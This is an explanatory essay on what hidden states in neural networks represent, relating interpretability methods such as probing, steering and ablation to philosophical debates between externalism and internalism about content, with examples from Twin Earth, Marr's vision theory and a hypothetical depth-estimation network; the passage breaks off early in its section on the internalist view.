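# What hidden states represent: neural networks and content-involving computation in cognitive science

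## What it means for a hidden state to represent something

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers often state their findings as claims about representation, such as that a unit in an image classifier represents a curved edge, or that a pattern in a language model represents a city. Cognitive scientists have long made such claims about brains, and philosophers have long disagreed about what the claims mean and what would make them true. That disagreement now applies to artificial networks too, because interpretability researchers have adopted the same vocabulary and, arguably, some of the commitments that come with it.

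A typical recent claim comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal representations of emotion concepts such as "desperate", "calm" and "afraid", and that each is a direction in the space of the model's activations. Most of the terms in this claim need explaining before anyone can assess whether it is true.

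### Reading and changing a hidden state

A neural network consists of nodes joined by weighted connections, and each node has an activation, which is a number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, input nodes get their activations from outside the network. Every other node takes a weighted sum of the activations that feed into it and applies a fixed function to the total. The nodes between input and output are the hidden nodes, and in a deep network they form many layers. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

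A hidden state is the pattern of activation in one of these intermediate layers on a given input, written as a list of numbers, or vector. "Hidden" is slightly misleading, since anyone with a copy of the network can print the numbers out. But nobody can tell what the numbers are about, if anything, just by looking at them.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and writes to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study of Claude models, reports that at the first layer this vector encodes little more than the current token's identity, and that at the last layer one matrix multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token. Researchers are interested in the hidden states between these two layers.

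A hidden state h containing n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. If d is a vector of length one, the projection h·d measures how far that point lies along the direction of d. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of h and d and adding the results. When researchers say that a direction represents a property, they mean in part that this number tends to be high when the property is present and low when it is absent.

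Sofroniew and colleagues found their directions by averaging. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, covering 171 emotion words, with 100 topics and twelve stories per topic for each. They recorded the hidden states from the fiftieth token of each story onward, averaged them over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. What is left for "desperate" is the way the typical desperate story displaces the hidden state from the typical emotional story. (They then removed the main directions along which hidden states vary on emotionally neutral text, because these had contaminated the readings.)

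Such a direction is a simple probe when it is used for measurement. A probe is a classifier or regression trained to read a property off hidden states. To check these probes, researchers used a message in which a user reports having taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain. They changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the probes' readings changed with it. This is evidence that the probes don't merely respond to emotional vocabulary.

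It doesn't yet show that the information makes any difference to what the model does. For that, researchers intervene: they change a hidden state and observe the effect on later processing and output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction associated with which language a model writes in, uses two standard kinds of intervention. Leaving out a scaling term, they are

h′ = h + αd (steering)

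h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d (ablation)

Steering pushes the hidden state along d by an amount that α controls. Ablation resets the component along d to its value at a reference point μ and leaves everything orthogonal to d unchanged. The study's control is a push of the same length in a random direction. If random pushes had the same effect, the result would show only that the network is easy to disturb.

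Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players from their wins and losses. Then they steered the model by adding an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely followed each probe's correlation with the model's unsteered choices (r = 0.85).

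Reading and steering should be used together, because a property can be perfectly readable in a hidden state that has no influence on the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes this point and treats the combination as a strictly stronger test than either method alone. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds that the best direction for reading a property need not be the direction along which the two classes of input differ on average. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise. But the second unit's average is the same whether or not the signal is present, so the classes differ on average only along the first unit. These measurements don't determine which direction is the representation, and that question is not well posed until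 we distinguish the thing that represents from the thing represented.

### Vehicles and contents

Interpretability researchers usually use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for the different thing it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for these researchers, collects examples of both uses. In one well-known paper, features are connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but elsewhere in the same paper they are things that neurons detect, such as the heads of dogs.

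Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that represents something, such as a unit, a direction in activation space, or a whole vector. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is accurate and when it is in error. On a paper map, the printed line is a vehicle and its content concerns the coast. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction partly because it separates the question of what a model represents (dogs, or only fluffy-looking things?) from the question of which part of the network represents it.

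Sofroniew and colleagues have specified the "desperate" direction exactly as a vehicle. They describe its content as the broad concept of desperation, and say the direction is active wherever that concept is relevant to the present context and to predicting the text that follows. This is reasonable but leaves open what the activation represents. It may represent that somebody in the passage is desperate, in which case strong activation on a passage about a calm person is a mistake. It may represent that desperate-sounding words are likely to follow, in which case the same activation is accurate if they do. Or it may only represent the concept, without representing anything that could be true or false. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, warn that talk of "features" blurs this difference between representing a property and representing a whole fact.

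Vehicles can also be less concrete than a direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses networks that match a high-level algorithm only after a transformation of their activations, such as a rotation. In such a network, the vehicle that carries a given content may not correspond to any neuron or group of neurons.

The same activation pattern can also occur with different content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes taking activation patterns from one language model, Qwen2, and inserting them into another, Phi-3. This measurably shifted Phi-3's output towards the neighbourhood of the original input, but the text Phi-3 then freely generated differed in subject from the source. The paper therefore claims to have transferred a vehicle and makes no claim about content. Even the claim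 about the vehicle could be disputed, because under Williams and colleagues' definition something is a vehicle only because of the job it does, and the pattern may not do the same job in Phi-3.

### Two questions about content

The question of grounding is what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues ask, for example, what makes a representation about cats and not about dogs or cat-shaped things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their firing correlates with an edge in the image, with a boundary between two objects, and with an element of visual texture. The edge in the image is a proximal property, meaning a property of the input; for a language model, the proximal properties would be properties of tokens. The boundary between objects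 is a distal property, meaning a property of things in the world. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the cells represent, so a theory of grounding has to appeal to something else, perhaps how the rest of the system uses the state, or the state's history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws the lesson from the philosophical literature that content depends on what a system is set up to do with a state as well as on what produces the state.

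Individuation is a separate issue, concerning what makes two states count as the same type. The philosopher Tyler Burge compares psychology with physiology on this point. Whether an organ is a heart depends roughly on whether its function, in its normal environment, is to pump blood, so physiologists sort organs partly by facts outside the organ. Do scientists similarly sort computational states by what they represent, or do they sort them by intrinsic form and add the content afterwards?

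The question of what gives a hidden state its content is separate from the question of whether that content helps classify the state, though people often confuse the two. Somebody could hold that a network's training history grounds the content of its hidden states and still deny that content helps classify them. Frances Egan holds a roughly similar view about vision. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, she argues that the contents computational theories attribute to perceptual states typically depend on the environment, but that the states don't have those contents essentially, so the same computational state could have had different content or none. Burge disagrees. As Shagrir reports his view in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, a change in content may change which computation the system performs.

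### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment did much to popularize the idea that content might depend on the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes it at length. In the thought experiment, Oscar is a competent English speaker on Earth in about 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water. Twin Earth is a planet that matches Earth molecule for molecule, down to a duplicate of Oscar, except that wherever Earth has H₂O, Twin Earth has XYZ, a different compound with similar observable properties. XYZ fills its lakes and falls as rain.

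Twin Oscar accepts the sentence "Water is wet" just as readily as Oscar does. Putnam argues that he is nevertheless not talking about water. People use "water" for a natural kind, a stuff whose samples share some underlying nature, whether or not anyone has discovered yet what that nature is. The samples around Twin Oscar are all XYZ, and he has never had any dealings with H₂O. So two speakers who are alike on the inside refer to different substances, and what is inside them cannot be enough to fix the reference. (Oscar's body is itself mostly water, which spoils the duplication. Putnam had other examples, with beeches and elms or with aluminium and molybdenum, that avoid the difficulty.)

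Burge extended this argument from words to thoughts. On his view, when Oscar thinks that water quenches thirst, his twin has a thought with a different content, which we might express as the thought that *twin-water* quenches thirst. Burge also argued that differences between communities can change the content of a thought, just as chemical differences can. In his example, a man who doesn't know that arthritis is a disease of the joints believes, falsely, that he has it in his thigh. Burge holds that if everything inside the man were the same but his community used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, his belief would have a different content and could well be true.

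These cases show how to distinguish narrow content from wide content. Narrow content is fixed by a system's internal states alone, so exact internal duplicates must share it. Wide content depends partly on the system's environment or history, so internal duplicates can differ in it. Philosophers dispute whether any content is narrow, and a minority dispute whether Putnam and Burge have shown that any is wide. Nobody can make an exact duplicate of a person, but people routinely duplicate networks by copying a file of weights, and the two copies can receive their inputs from quite different sources.

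### Size from angle, described twice

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing device. The level of computational theory covers what mapping the device carries out from one kind of information to another, and why that mapping suits the task. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps by which it gets from the former to the latter. The level of hardware covers how neurons or transistors carry out those steps.

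Perceptual psychologists describe the visual system as estimating an object's size from the stimulation of the retina together with an estimate of the object's distance. The geometry is simple. An object of width s at distance D takes up an angle θ in the field of view. Half the object and the line of sight form a right-angled triangle, so tan(θ/2) = (s/2)/D, and therefore

s = 2D tan(θ/2).

An object that takes up 2 degrees at 5 metres is about 0.17 metres across. The equation relating size to angle and distance belongs to Marr's computational theory, and it does not specify the algorithm. A system could look up the tangent in a table or multiply the distance by the angle in radians, which for this object gives the same answer to within 0.02 millimetres.

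A formal description of the process includes only the numbers (or, at a lower level, only the activations that encode them). The system takes in 5 and 2 and puts out 0.17. That description is correct, but it fits other systems equally well. A lighting designer's spreadsheet uses the same formula to calculate the width of the spot a lamp casts on the floor from the lamp's height and beam angle. For a lamp 5 metres up with a 2-degree beam, it also returns 0.17.

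A content-involving description, in the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's term, identifies states partly by what they represent. Here, the visual system uses estimates of the object's distance and visual angle to estimate its size. That description doesn't fit the spreadsheet, since nothing in it concerns the size of a seen object. The content-involving description also allows for an error that the formal one leaves out, in which the system applies the formula correctly but gets the size wrong. For example, if the object is 10 metres away and the visual system puts it at 5, the system will estimate its width at half the true value of about 0.35 metres.

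Marr describes his top level as a mapping between kinds of *information*, which could mean a mapping between numbers or one between distances, angles and sizes. His levels therefore don't settle which description the science needs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is plausible that perceptual psychologists classify estimates of size and depth by their relations to particular sizes and depths in the world, and that internal duplicates could differ in those relations. If so, psychologists classify the estimates by wide content.

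A language model provides a fairly close parallel. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives only tokens. They found that it adds up the lengths of successive tokens to get a character count. The vehicle of this count is a position along a curve in activation space, and later operations twist the curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the line. They tested this account with interventions, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call visual illusions. Here too, we can describe the computation purely formally, as a point moving along a curve and a matrix rotating it. We can also describe it in terms of content, as using a character count to estimate the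 remaining space. The term "illusion" makes sense only on the content-involving description, because a position on a curve can be mistaken only if it represents something.

### The argument from analogy

The case for describing networks in the way that cognitive scientists describe perception comes down to four steps.

1. Cognitive science identifies some computational states by their content.
2. Certain conditions warrant those attributions of content.
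3. Hidden states of trained networks meet the same conditions.
4. So networks warrant the same kind of description.

Step 1 partly reports on a science, since perceptual psychologists do speak of estimates of size. But it also raises the philosophical question of individuation again, which is whether content *identifies* the states or merely labels states that the theory has already picked out by other means. Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, observes that theories of vision typically posit structures that represent edges, but that there is "surprisingly little consensus" about how to understand such claims.

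The conditions in step 2 are also a philosophical matter, though scientific practice constrains the answer. Baker and colleagues list four conditions that an internal state might meet: it carries information about something, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format that later processes could use, and those processes actually use it. They decline to say which of these a state must meet to count as a representation, because they think different research projects need different notions. Others are more demanding, including Jacqueline Harding, who has turned philosophical criteria for representation into tests for language models.

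We can test whether hidden states represent something only after we decide what representation requires. If a state need only carry information and affect the output, the emotion study already provides good evidence for step 3. If the state must also have the right history, or the right relation to things outside the text, probing and steering cannot establish that it represents something, because those methods examine only the network and its behaviour.

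The conclusion follows only if the conditions are sufficient wherever they occur. A critic can accept that use and correlation justify attributing content to states in an animal, but argue that they do so only because the animal also perceives things and acts on them, and descends from ancestors that did so successfully. A network that has processed only text lacks this background. A defender of the argument must then either show that the background makes no difference or add it to the conditions in step 2 and check whether networks meet them all.

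The meaning of "the same kind of description" depends on which of three views one takes. Externalists hold that the relevant content is wide, so two copies of one network could differ in what their hidden states represent. Internalists hold that some content is narrow, so the copies must share it, and that this narrow content can provide the explanations needed. On Egan's deflationary view, the computational theory proper specifies a mathematical function, and content is a gloss that the theorist adds to help explain how computing that function amounts to seeing an edge or judging a size. A deflationist can accept step 4, since on her reading it requires only that networks get the same gloss as brains.

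## The externalist view: content depends on the environment

The Twin Earth thought experiment is about words and beliefs, and a vision scientist could accept it without changing how they work. Externalism about computation bears more directly on the science. It holds that computational theories of perception sort internal states partly by their wide content, so a change in a system's surroundings can change which computation the system performs. Shagrir points out that this view needs two premises. The first is that content helps to individuate computational states, and the second is that the content that does so is wide. Many philosophers accept wide content, but far fewer accept that content individuates computational states. Jerry Fodor, who argued that thinking is computation over an inner language, eventually accepted wide content but still denied, as Egan does, that it individuates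 computational states. Externalists therefore mainly have to defend the first premise.

### Burge's argument from Marr

Burge argued for both premises in 1986, in *Individualism and Psychology*. He opposed what he called "individualism", the view that two people who are alike in every internal physical respect must be in the same psychological states. He proposed to test this view against the practice of a successful science, and he chose Marr's theory of vision.

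Marr's theory relies on facts about the world as well as facts about the viewer. Francescotti (1991) gives an example in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*. Early in visual processing, filters of several widths scan the image for sudden changes in light intensity. A filter registers such a change as a zero-crossing, a point where its output passes from positive to negative. When filters of different widths have zero-crossings at the same point, Marr takes them to correspond to a single thing in the scene, such as an edge or a shadow. The mathematics of the filters doesn't guarantee this. Marr justifies it with the physical fact that the things that produce intensity changes (shadows, folds in a surface, changes in how much light the surface reflects) are in particular places and don't spread across the scene like waves. If they did spread, the filters would operate as before, but their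 agreement would no longer be good evidence of a single thing.

*Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991) describes another assumption of this kind, due to Shimon Ullman. Ullman proved that three views of four points are enough to determine their three-dimensional arrangement, provided that the points belong to a rigid body and don't all lie in one plane. A visual system that interprets moving points as parts of rigid bodies will usually be right on Earth, where most things are rigid, but it would do badly in a world where most things change shape as they move, as jellyfish do.

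Burge concludes from features like these that the theory individuates visual states by what normally causes them. Egan sets out his argument in seven steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Marr's theory is intentional, meaning that it describes visual states as being about things.
2. It individuates its basic representations by the physical items that normally cause them and to which they normally apply.
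3. So if those physical conditions were regularly different, the representations would have different content.
4. Different physical conditions, perhaps with different laws of optics, could produce exactly the same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
5. In that case the person's visual states would have different content, although her whole internal physical history might be the same.
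6. The theory individuates some perceptual states by their content.
7. So individualism is false of the theory of vision.

Burge's example for steps 4 and 5 involves shadows and cracks. Imagine a woman whose visual system goes into a certain state, V, whenever a thin dark line of a certain size appears in the retinal image. In her world, thin shadows normally cause V. Now and then a crack of the same size causes it instead, and then she sees the crack as a shadow and is mistaken. Her duplicate lives in a world where the lighting or the laws of optics are different. Shadows of that kind never show up there, and cracks normally cause the same line on the retina and the same state V. (It helps to suppose that the marks are too small to matter to anyone's survival, so that the two women's behaviour has no reason to diverge.)

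Burge concludes that V represents a shadow in the first woman and a crack in the second. If a crack now causes V in both women, the first is under an illusion and the second sees correctly, although nothing inside them differs.

The word "normally" matters because if everything that ever causes V counted towards its content, V would represent shadows-or-cracks, and the first woman could never be wrong about a crack. (Gabriel Segal, who reads Marr as an internalist, does give V a single content that covers both.) Burge privileges the normal cause because Marr wanted to explain how people get accurate information about their surroundings under normal conditions. Such an explanation needs a standard of accuracy, which Burge takes from the normal environment.

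Francescotti objects to step 2. He grants that Marr's theory refers to the environment in all the ways Burge describes. It concerns how we see external objects, it relies on general facts about the world, and Marr uses facts about what people can reliably detect to decide what content a representation has. But a theory can use a fact to describe something without making that fact part of what the thing is. Francescotti imagines a psychologist who identifies mental states with brain states. Her theory gives physical duplicates the same mental states, so it is as individualistic as a theory can be. She would still need to list the environmental conditions under which the brain states give accurate perception, since they don't do so in total darkness or when an electrode is stimulating the visual cortex.

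This seems right about the background assumptions, since anybody who explains why a method works has to mention the circumstances in which it works. But it may not refute Burge's claim about how the theory assigns content. He says that if vision scientists met a species that successfully interacted with different visible properties, they would attribute different types of representation to it, even if its physical mechanisms were the same as ours. This prediction is hard to check, because vision scientists have never had to classify duplicates from worlds with different optics. *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* also concludes that Marr's theory gives no reason to think that the environment individuates visual states. Egan goes further and rejects step 1. So Marr's theory is at best disputed evidence for externalism, and externalists would do better with an argument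 that doesn't depend on how we interpret his book.

### What a formal explanation leaves out

Peacocke offered such an argument in 1994. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, quotes its central passage to answer it. Peacocke observes that psychologists often try to explain facts that involve content, such as the fact that somebody sees a wall as five metres away. On the purely formal view of computation, a computational explanation shows how one formally described state leads to another. The second state may well be what seeing the wall that way consists in. But this explains only why a state with a certain form occurred, not why the person came to be in a state with that content. If psychology worked like this, Peacocke says, there would be "a massive mismatch between means and ends".

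Suppose we want to explain why somebody judged an object to be 0.17 metres across. A formal explanation accounts for the figure 0.17, but it would account equally well for the same figure in a lighting designer's spreadsheet. To explain the judgement about width, we have to add that 0.17 stands for a width in metres, which the formal explanation leaves out.

Egan replies that we should simply add an interpretation to the formal theory. The formal theory describes a mechanism, and the interpretation specifies which of its states vary with depth and surface orientation in the organism's normal environment. Together they explain how the mechanism enables the organism to see. Her example is a device that computes depth from the disparity between two retinal images. If light travelled along bent paths, the device would produce the same mathematical output from the same input, but we could no longer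 interpret that output as depth. She concludes that a theory can explain facts about content without classifying states by their content. She also complains that Peacocke hasn't sufficiently explained what a content-involving algorithm would be.

Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, replies that only content-involving explanations can answer certain "how" questions. He also claims that they support counterfactuals about content and have a generality that formal explanations lack. In the size estimate, "from its distance and its visual angle" explains how a viewer judged the object's width, which a list of transitions between uninterpreted states does not. The content-involving explanation also implies that if she had taken the object to be twice as far away, she would have judged it twice as wide. The same explanation can be true of two creatures that encode distance differently,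 one by how fast a neuron fires and the other by which neuron fires, even if no formal description above the level of the input-output function fits both.

Egan could accept nearly all of this. She can say that the interpretation supplies the "how" answer and the counterfactual, and that this is what interpretations are for. The point about generality is harder for her to accommodate, but each kind of description captures something the other misses. A content-involving description groups together systems that represent the same thing in different formats, while a formal description groups together duplicates in different environments and lets us predict what each would do if it were moved.

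If Peacocke's argument works, it shows that some computational explanations must involve content, but not that the content is wide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Murat Aydede recommends a content-involving account on which the content is narrow, and Shagrir's version is neutral between wide and narrow content. The externalist still needs something like the shadows and cracks example to show that the content depends on the environment.

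### Whether perception has a formal level

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge contends in his later work that formal descriptions of the mind play no significant role in the science of perception, or in the study of theoretical and practical reasoning. Perceptual psychologists describe states by the shapes, sizes and colours that they represent, and neuroscientists describe the underlying neurons. A formal description would have to sit between these two, leaving out content as neuroscience does but remaining abstract enough to fit systems built from different materials. Burge asks what such a description would contribute. He thinks the burden of proof falls on those who defend it, whereas most people in this debate assume that a formal description is available and ask what content adds to it.

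In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge explains why he thinks the neural description can't replace the psychological one either. Taken alone, it covers only what happens inside the individual, whereas perceptual psychology studies how perceivers are related to their surroundings, including when they see accurately and when they have illusions. He also thinks scientists can legitimately use the notion of representation without translating it into the terms of physics or biology, because it figures in good explanations.

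Fodor and others object that we want a *local* account of the system, one that explains how its mechanism works without referring to its history or surroundings. Burge can reply that neuroscience provides this. Whether we also need a formal account depends partly on what cognitive scientists do, which is disputed. Calzavarini and Paternoster argued in 2022 that formal descriptions play an important explanatory role in current cognitive science.

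Michael Rescorla's proposal is meant to show that the mathematical theory of computation can apply to the mind even if content individuates computational states. The two seems to conflict because philosophers usually assume that the standard mathematical models describe their states without reference to content. His proposal concerns the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite table of instructions. A typical instruction might be to write B, move one cell to the right and go into state 7 if the machine reads A while in state 3.

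The table doesn't specify what makes two marks count as the same symbol. Rescorla argues that it could be their wide content, rather than something like their shape, as people usually assume. We could stipulate, for instance, that a mark counts as an A only if it represents a depth of five metres. The instruction would keep the same wording, be just as mechanical, and still not mention depth. But it would now govern transitions between states that have their contents essentially, which partly answers Egan's complaint about content-involving algorithms.

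Oddly, Rescorla's proposal implies that two physically identical machines in different environments could be using different symbols, and so carrying out different computations, even though no inspection of the tapes would reveal it. An externalist has to accept this, since it is Burge's conclusion about perception applied to a simpler device. The proposal is best taken as a defence, showing that the mathematics of computation is compatible with typing symbols by wide content, though it is equally compatible with typing them by shape.

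### Fodor's objection: only internal causes act

Suppose Oscar reaches for a glass of water while Twin Oscar reaches for a glass of twin-water. The chemistry of the local lakes can influence what either man does only by influencing his brain, and their brains are alike. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor concluded that their mental states have the same causal powers. He also held that sciences classify things by their causal powers, so scientific psychology should classify the two men's states together, however we ordinarily describe them.

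Fodor supported this with a deliberately absurd example, which Egan recounts. In it, every particle in the universe is an H-particle when a certain dime of Fodor's is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. By turning over the dime, Fodor can change the type of every particle without affecting how any of them behaves. No physicist would want this classification, and Fodor thinks classifying mental states by wide content is the same kind of mistake.

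Burge answers that the objection confuses causing a state with classifying it. "Causation is local," he writes, and he adds that individuation may still presuppose facts about the environment. On his view, water affects what happens in Oscar's head only through his nerves, but when we classify the resulting states, we may take into account what they are normally related to.

Egan, who is not an externalist, agrees that Fodor's argument fails. She argues that the H-particle classification is useless because it explains nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain. If wide content were equally useless, psychologists should drop it. But they would have to find that out by doing psychology, because no general principle about causation settles the question.

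Fodor also tried to show that externalism leads to an absurdity. If we say that the twins behave differently because one asks for water and the other for twin-water, he argued, then their brains have different effects, and we must say that their brain states are of different types too. Egan replies with a parody about two telephone answering machines with identical circuits. One, designed for the singles market, answers "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and answers "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The messages sound the same, and although a linguist would count them as different, nobody would conclude that the circuits must be different.

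The parody also raises a problem for externalists who argue that the twins' mental states must differ because the twins do different things. The two machines produce different messages from the same kind of internal state because their settings differ. These externalists therefore need a further reason to think that the twins' states differ, and not just their circumstances.

Content might seem to have no causal influence if formal properties alone cause what a system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this worry with the shadow of a moving car, which moves in a regular way even though its position at one moment has no influence on its position at the next. Wide content looks especially vulnerable because it can vary while everything inside the system stays the same. Externalists insist that it can still be causally relevant, but they disagree about how, and their answers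 depend on contested theories of causation. Fodor later gave up on narrow content and proposed that formal mechanisms implement psychological laws about wide content.

### Stich's objection: science should classify by internal properties

In 1983, Stephen Stich objected that rigorous scientific explanations of the mind shouldn't take account of anything outside the subject's skin, though in everyday life we may sort people's thoughts by how they relate to the world. On his view, a science of the mind should treat Oscar and Twin Oscar as psychological duplicates. He proposed describing the mind formally, without reference to content.

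Burge replies to this with a comparison to hearts, which physiologists classify by their normal function. A heart in cardiac arrest isn't pumping, but it is still a heart, which is why we can say that something has gone wrong with it. If physiologists sorted organs only by what they were doing at the time, they couldn't describe failure. Similarly, psychologists who want to say that a perceptual state is mistaken need to classify it by something other than its current cause.

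Egan gives further examples from other sciences. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how the rock formed, whatever its microstructure. Biologists classify species partly by ancestry, so if animals identical to pterodactyls in every other respect evolved tomorrow, they would belong to a new species. Such categories can appear in scientific laws. One example is Cope's Law, which Egan states as the generalisation that unspecialised species tend to survive longer than specialised ones.

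These examples refute the principle that science never classifies things by their relations, but they don't show that perceptual psychology classifies its states this way. A follower of Stich could give up the principle and still dispute the narrower claim about perceptual psychology. They could also point out that sciences often classify the same object in more than one way. A researcher who studies how heart muscle contracts, for example, can mostly ignore what the heart is for. If perception is like that, wide content might be right for explaining how a creature copes with its surroundings, and a formal or neural classification might be right for explaining how the mechanism runs. Peacocke allows for both levels, while Burge is more sceptical about the formal one.

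### A network that estimates depth

The idea that descriptions of artificial systems should include wide content isn't new. *Individualism and the Cognitive Sciences*, a doctoral dissertation, argued that SHRDLU, an early AI program that conversed about a simulated world of toy blocks, embodies a theory that, like Marr's, attributes non-individualistic states. A network that estimates depth from images is a better test case because its task is close to the one Marr studied. Suppose such a network takes a single photograph and returns the distance in metres to the surface shown at each pixel.

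The geometry explains why the environment matters. If a camera has focal length f, measured in pixels, then an object of height S at distance Z takes up p = fS/Z pixels in the photograph. Therefore

Z = fS/p.

With f = 700, a car 1.5 metres tall that takes up 105 pixels is 10 metres away. The photograph supplies p and the camera determines f, but S cannot be measured from the photograph. A toy car half as tall, at half the distance, looks the same. To give the right distance, the network must in effect assume that things that look like cars are about as big as cars usually are, and it has to learn this assumption in training. Like Ullman's assumption that most things are rigid, it leads to correct answers in environments where it is true.

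A second team of engineers lives in an imaginary half-scale world, where the streets, cars, engineers and rulers are all half as big, so their metre is half of ours. They photograph their streets with a camera of the same f and train a network on the results. Their photographs match ours pixel for pixel, and their training labels contain the same numbers. If both teams also start from the same random weights and follow the same procedure, they will end up with exactly the same network, and each copy will return 10 when shown a car.

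The externalist says that our copy's output represents a distance of 10 metres and that theirs represents 5 metres. Each copy is accurate in its own environment. If we brought their network to one of our streets, it would return 10 for a car 10 metres away, but that output would still represent 5 metres, so the network would be wrong by a factor of two.

An internalist could reply that both copies represent the same thing, such as the ratio of the car's distance to its height, which is 6.7 in both worlds. But this doesn't fit what either team built the network to do, since each team trained it to produce absolute distances and would count an error in them as a failure.

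Only some hidden states would get wide content. The early layers of such a network would probably contain units that respond to local changes in brightness. Brightness in a photograph is a proximal property, and the photographs are the same in both worlds, so the externalist has no reason to give these units different contents in the two copies. The candidates for distal content would be states in later layers that vary with the distance or slant of a surface, or that distinguish an object's boundary from a shadow falling across it.

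Burge's account of perception suggests a way to look for hidden states that represent distal properties. In the 2014 interview he says that a perceiver must be able to discriminate whatever its perceptual states represent, and that this ability must belong to a perceptual constancy, a capacity to register the same property of a thing while the stimulation it produces changes. To test a network for this, a researcher could vary the light, paint and camera angle while keeping a surface at a fixed distance, and check that the hidden state's distance estimate stays the same. She could then make an object larger as it moves away, so that its image stays the same size, and check that the estimate changes. If it doesn't, the state may be tracking size in the image, which is proximal. She would also have to intervene on the state to find out whether later layers use it. But none of this could distinguish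 our network from its half-scale twin, which would get the same result on every test.

A depth network may not qualify as a perceiver on Burge's view. He ties the general character of perceptual content to the properties that animals had to deal with in eating, mating and navigating, before any of them could represent anything. A depth network has no such background. An externalist who wants to count it as a perceiver must say what replaces that background, and the usual suggestion is training.

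But suppose we do include it, and engineers install the network in a delivery robot. The robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, and it brakes when the output for the wall ahead falls to 2. On our streets it stops with half a metre to spare. In the half-scale world, with its camera lowered to match, it receives the same images and produces the same outputs, so it again brakes at 2, but the wall is only 1 metre away and the robot hits it. A formal description of the network is identical in the two cases up to the moment of braking. In the content-involving description, the robot stops safely on our streets because the network estimates the distance correctly, and crashes in the half-scale world because the network overestimates it.

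Egan would get the same explanation by combining the formal description with a statement of how the outputs relate to distances in each place. Her approach has an advantage with networks that it lacks with brains, because a network certainly has a formal level, written by engineers, whether or not vision science needs one. The weights, activations and arithmetic operations describe the network without mentioning content, and the description holds on any chip that can run the program. So Burge's scepticism about formal descriptions doesn't carry over to networks, even if he is right about perceptual psychology. An externalist about networks does better to follow Peacocke, accept both levels, and argue that the explanation of the robot's success belongs at the level that mentions distance.

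On this view, anyone who interprets the network needs information that isn't in the weights or the activations. They need to know which camera is used, because with a lens of twice the focal length, the car at 10 metres takes up 210 pixels, and a network that relies on apparent size as before will return 5. They also need to know what the training photographs showed, and how and in what units the engineers measured the distances in the labels.

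She must then decide which environment counts as normal, which can be hard. Suppose our engineers train a network on full-size streets and then run it for ten years in the half-scale world without retraining it. If the training environment determines the content, the network's estimates have been wrong by a factor of two for ten years. If the current environment determines it, the estimates became correct at some point, even though no weights changed. Burge traces the relevant causal relations to an individual's learning history or to the evolution of the capacities it inherits. The network has neither kind of history in the half-scale world, so by that standard its estimates are still wrong.

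## The internalist view: content depends only on the system

An internalist doesn't have to decide whether the network's estimates were wrong for all ten years. The network's weights stayed the same in the half-scale world, so its narrow content did too, and the internalist doesn't have to treat either environment as the normal one.

Internalists disagree about how large a role narrow content should play. Gabriel Segal and Tim Crane hold that all content is narrow, so they think Putnam and Burge misdescribed their examples. Others grant that ordinary content is often wide but argue that states have narrow content as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind* record a more modest claim, that psychologists can explain more if they cite narrow content, though they can still cite wide content.

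### Why a computational theory might want narrow content

Fodor's argument from causal powers relies on comparing things in the same surroundings. An astronaut who lifts a 100-kilogram weight on the Moon needn't be stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. By this standard, our depth network and its half-scale copy have the same causal powers.

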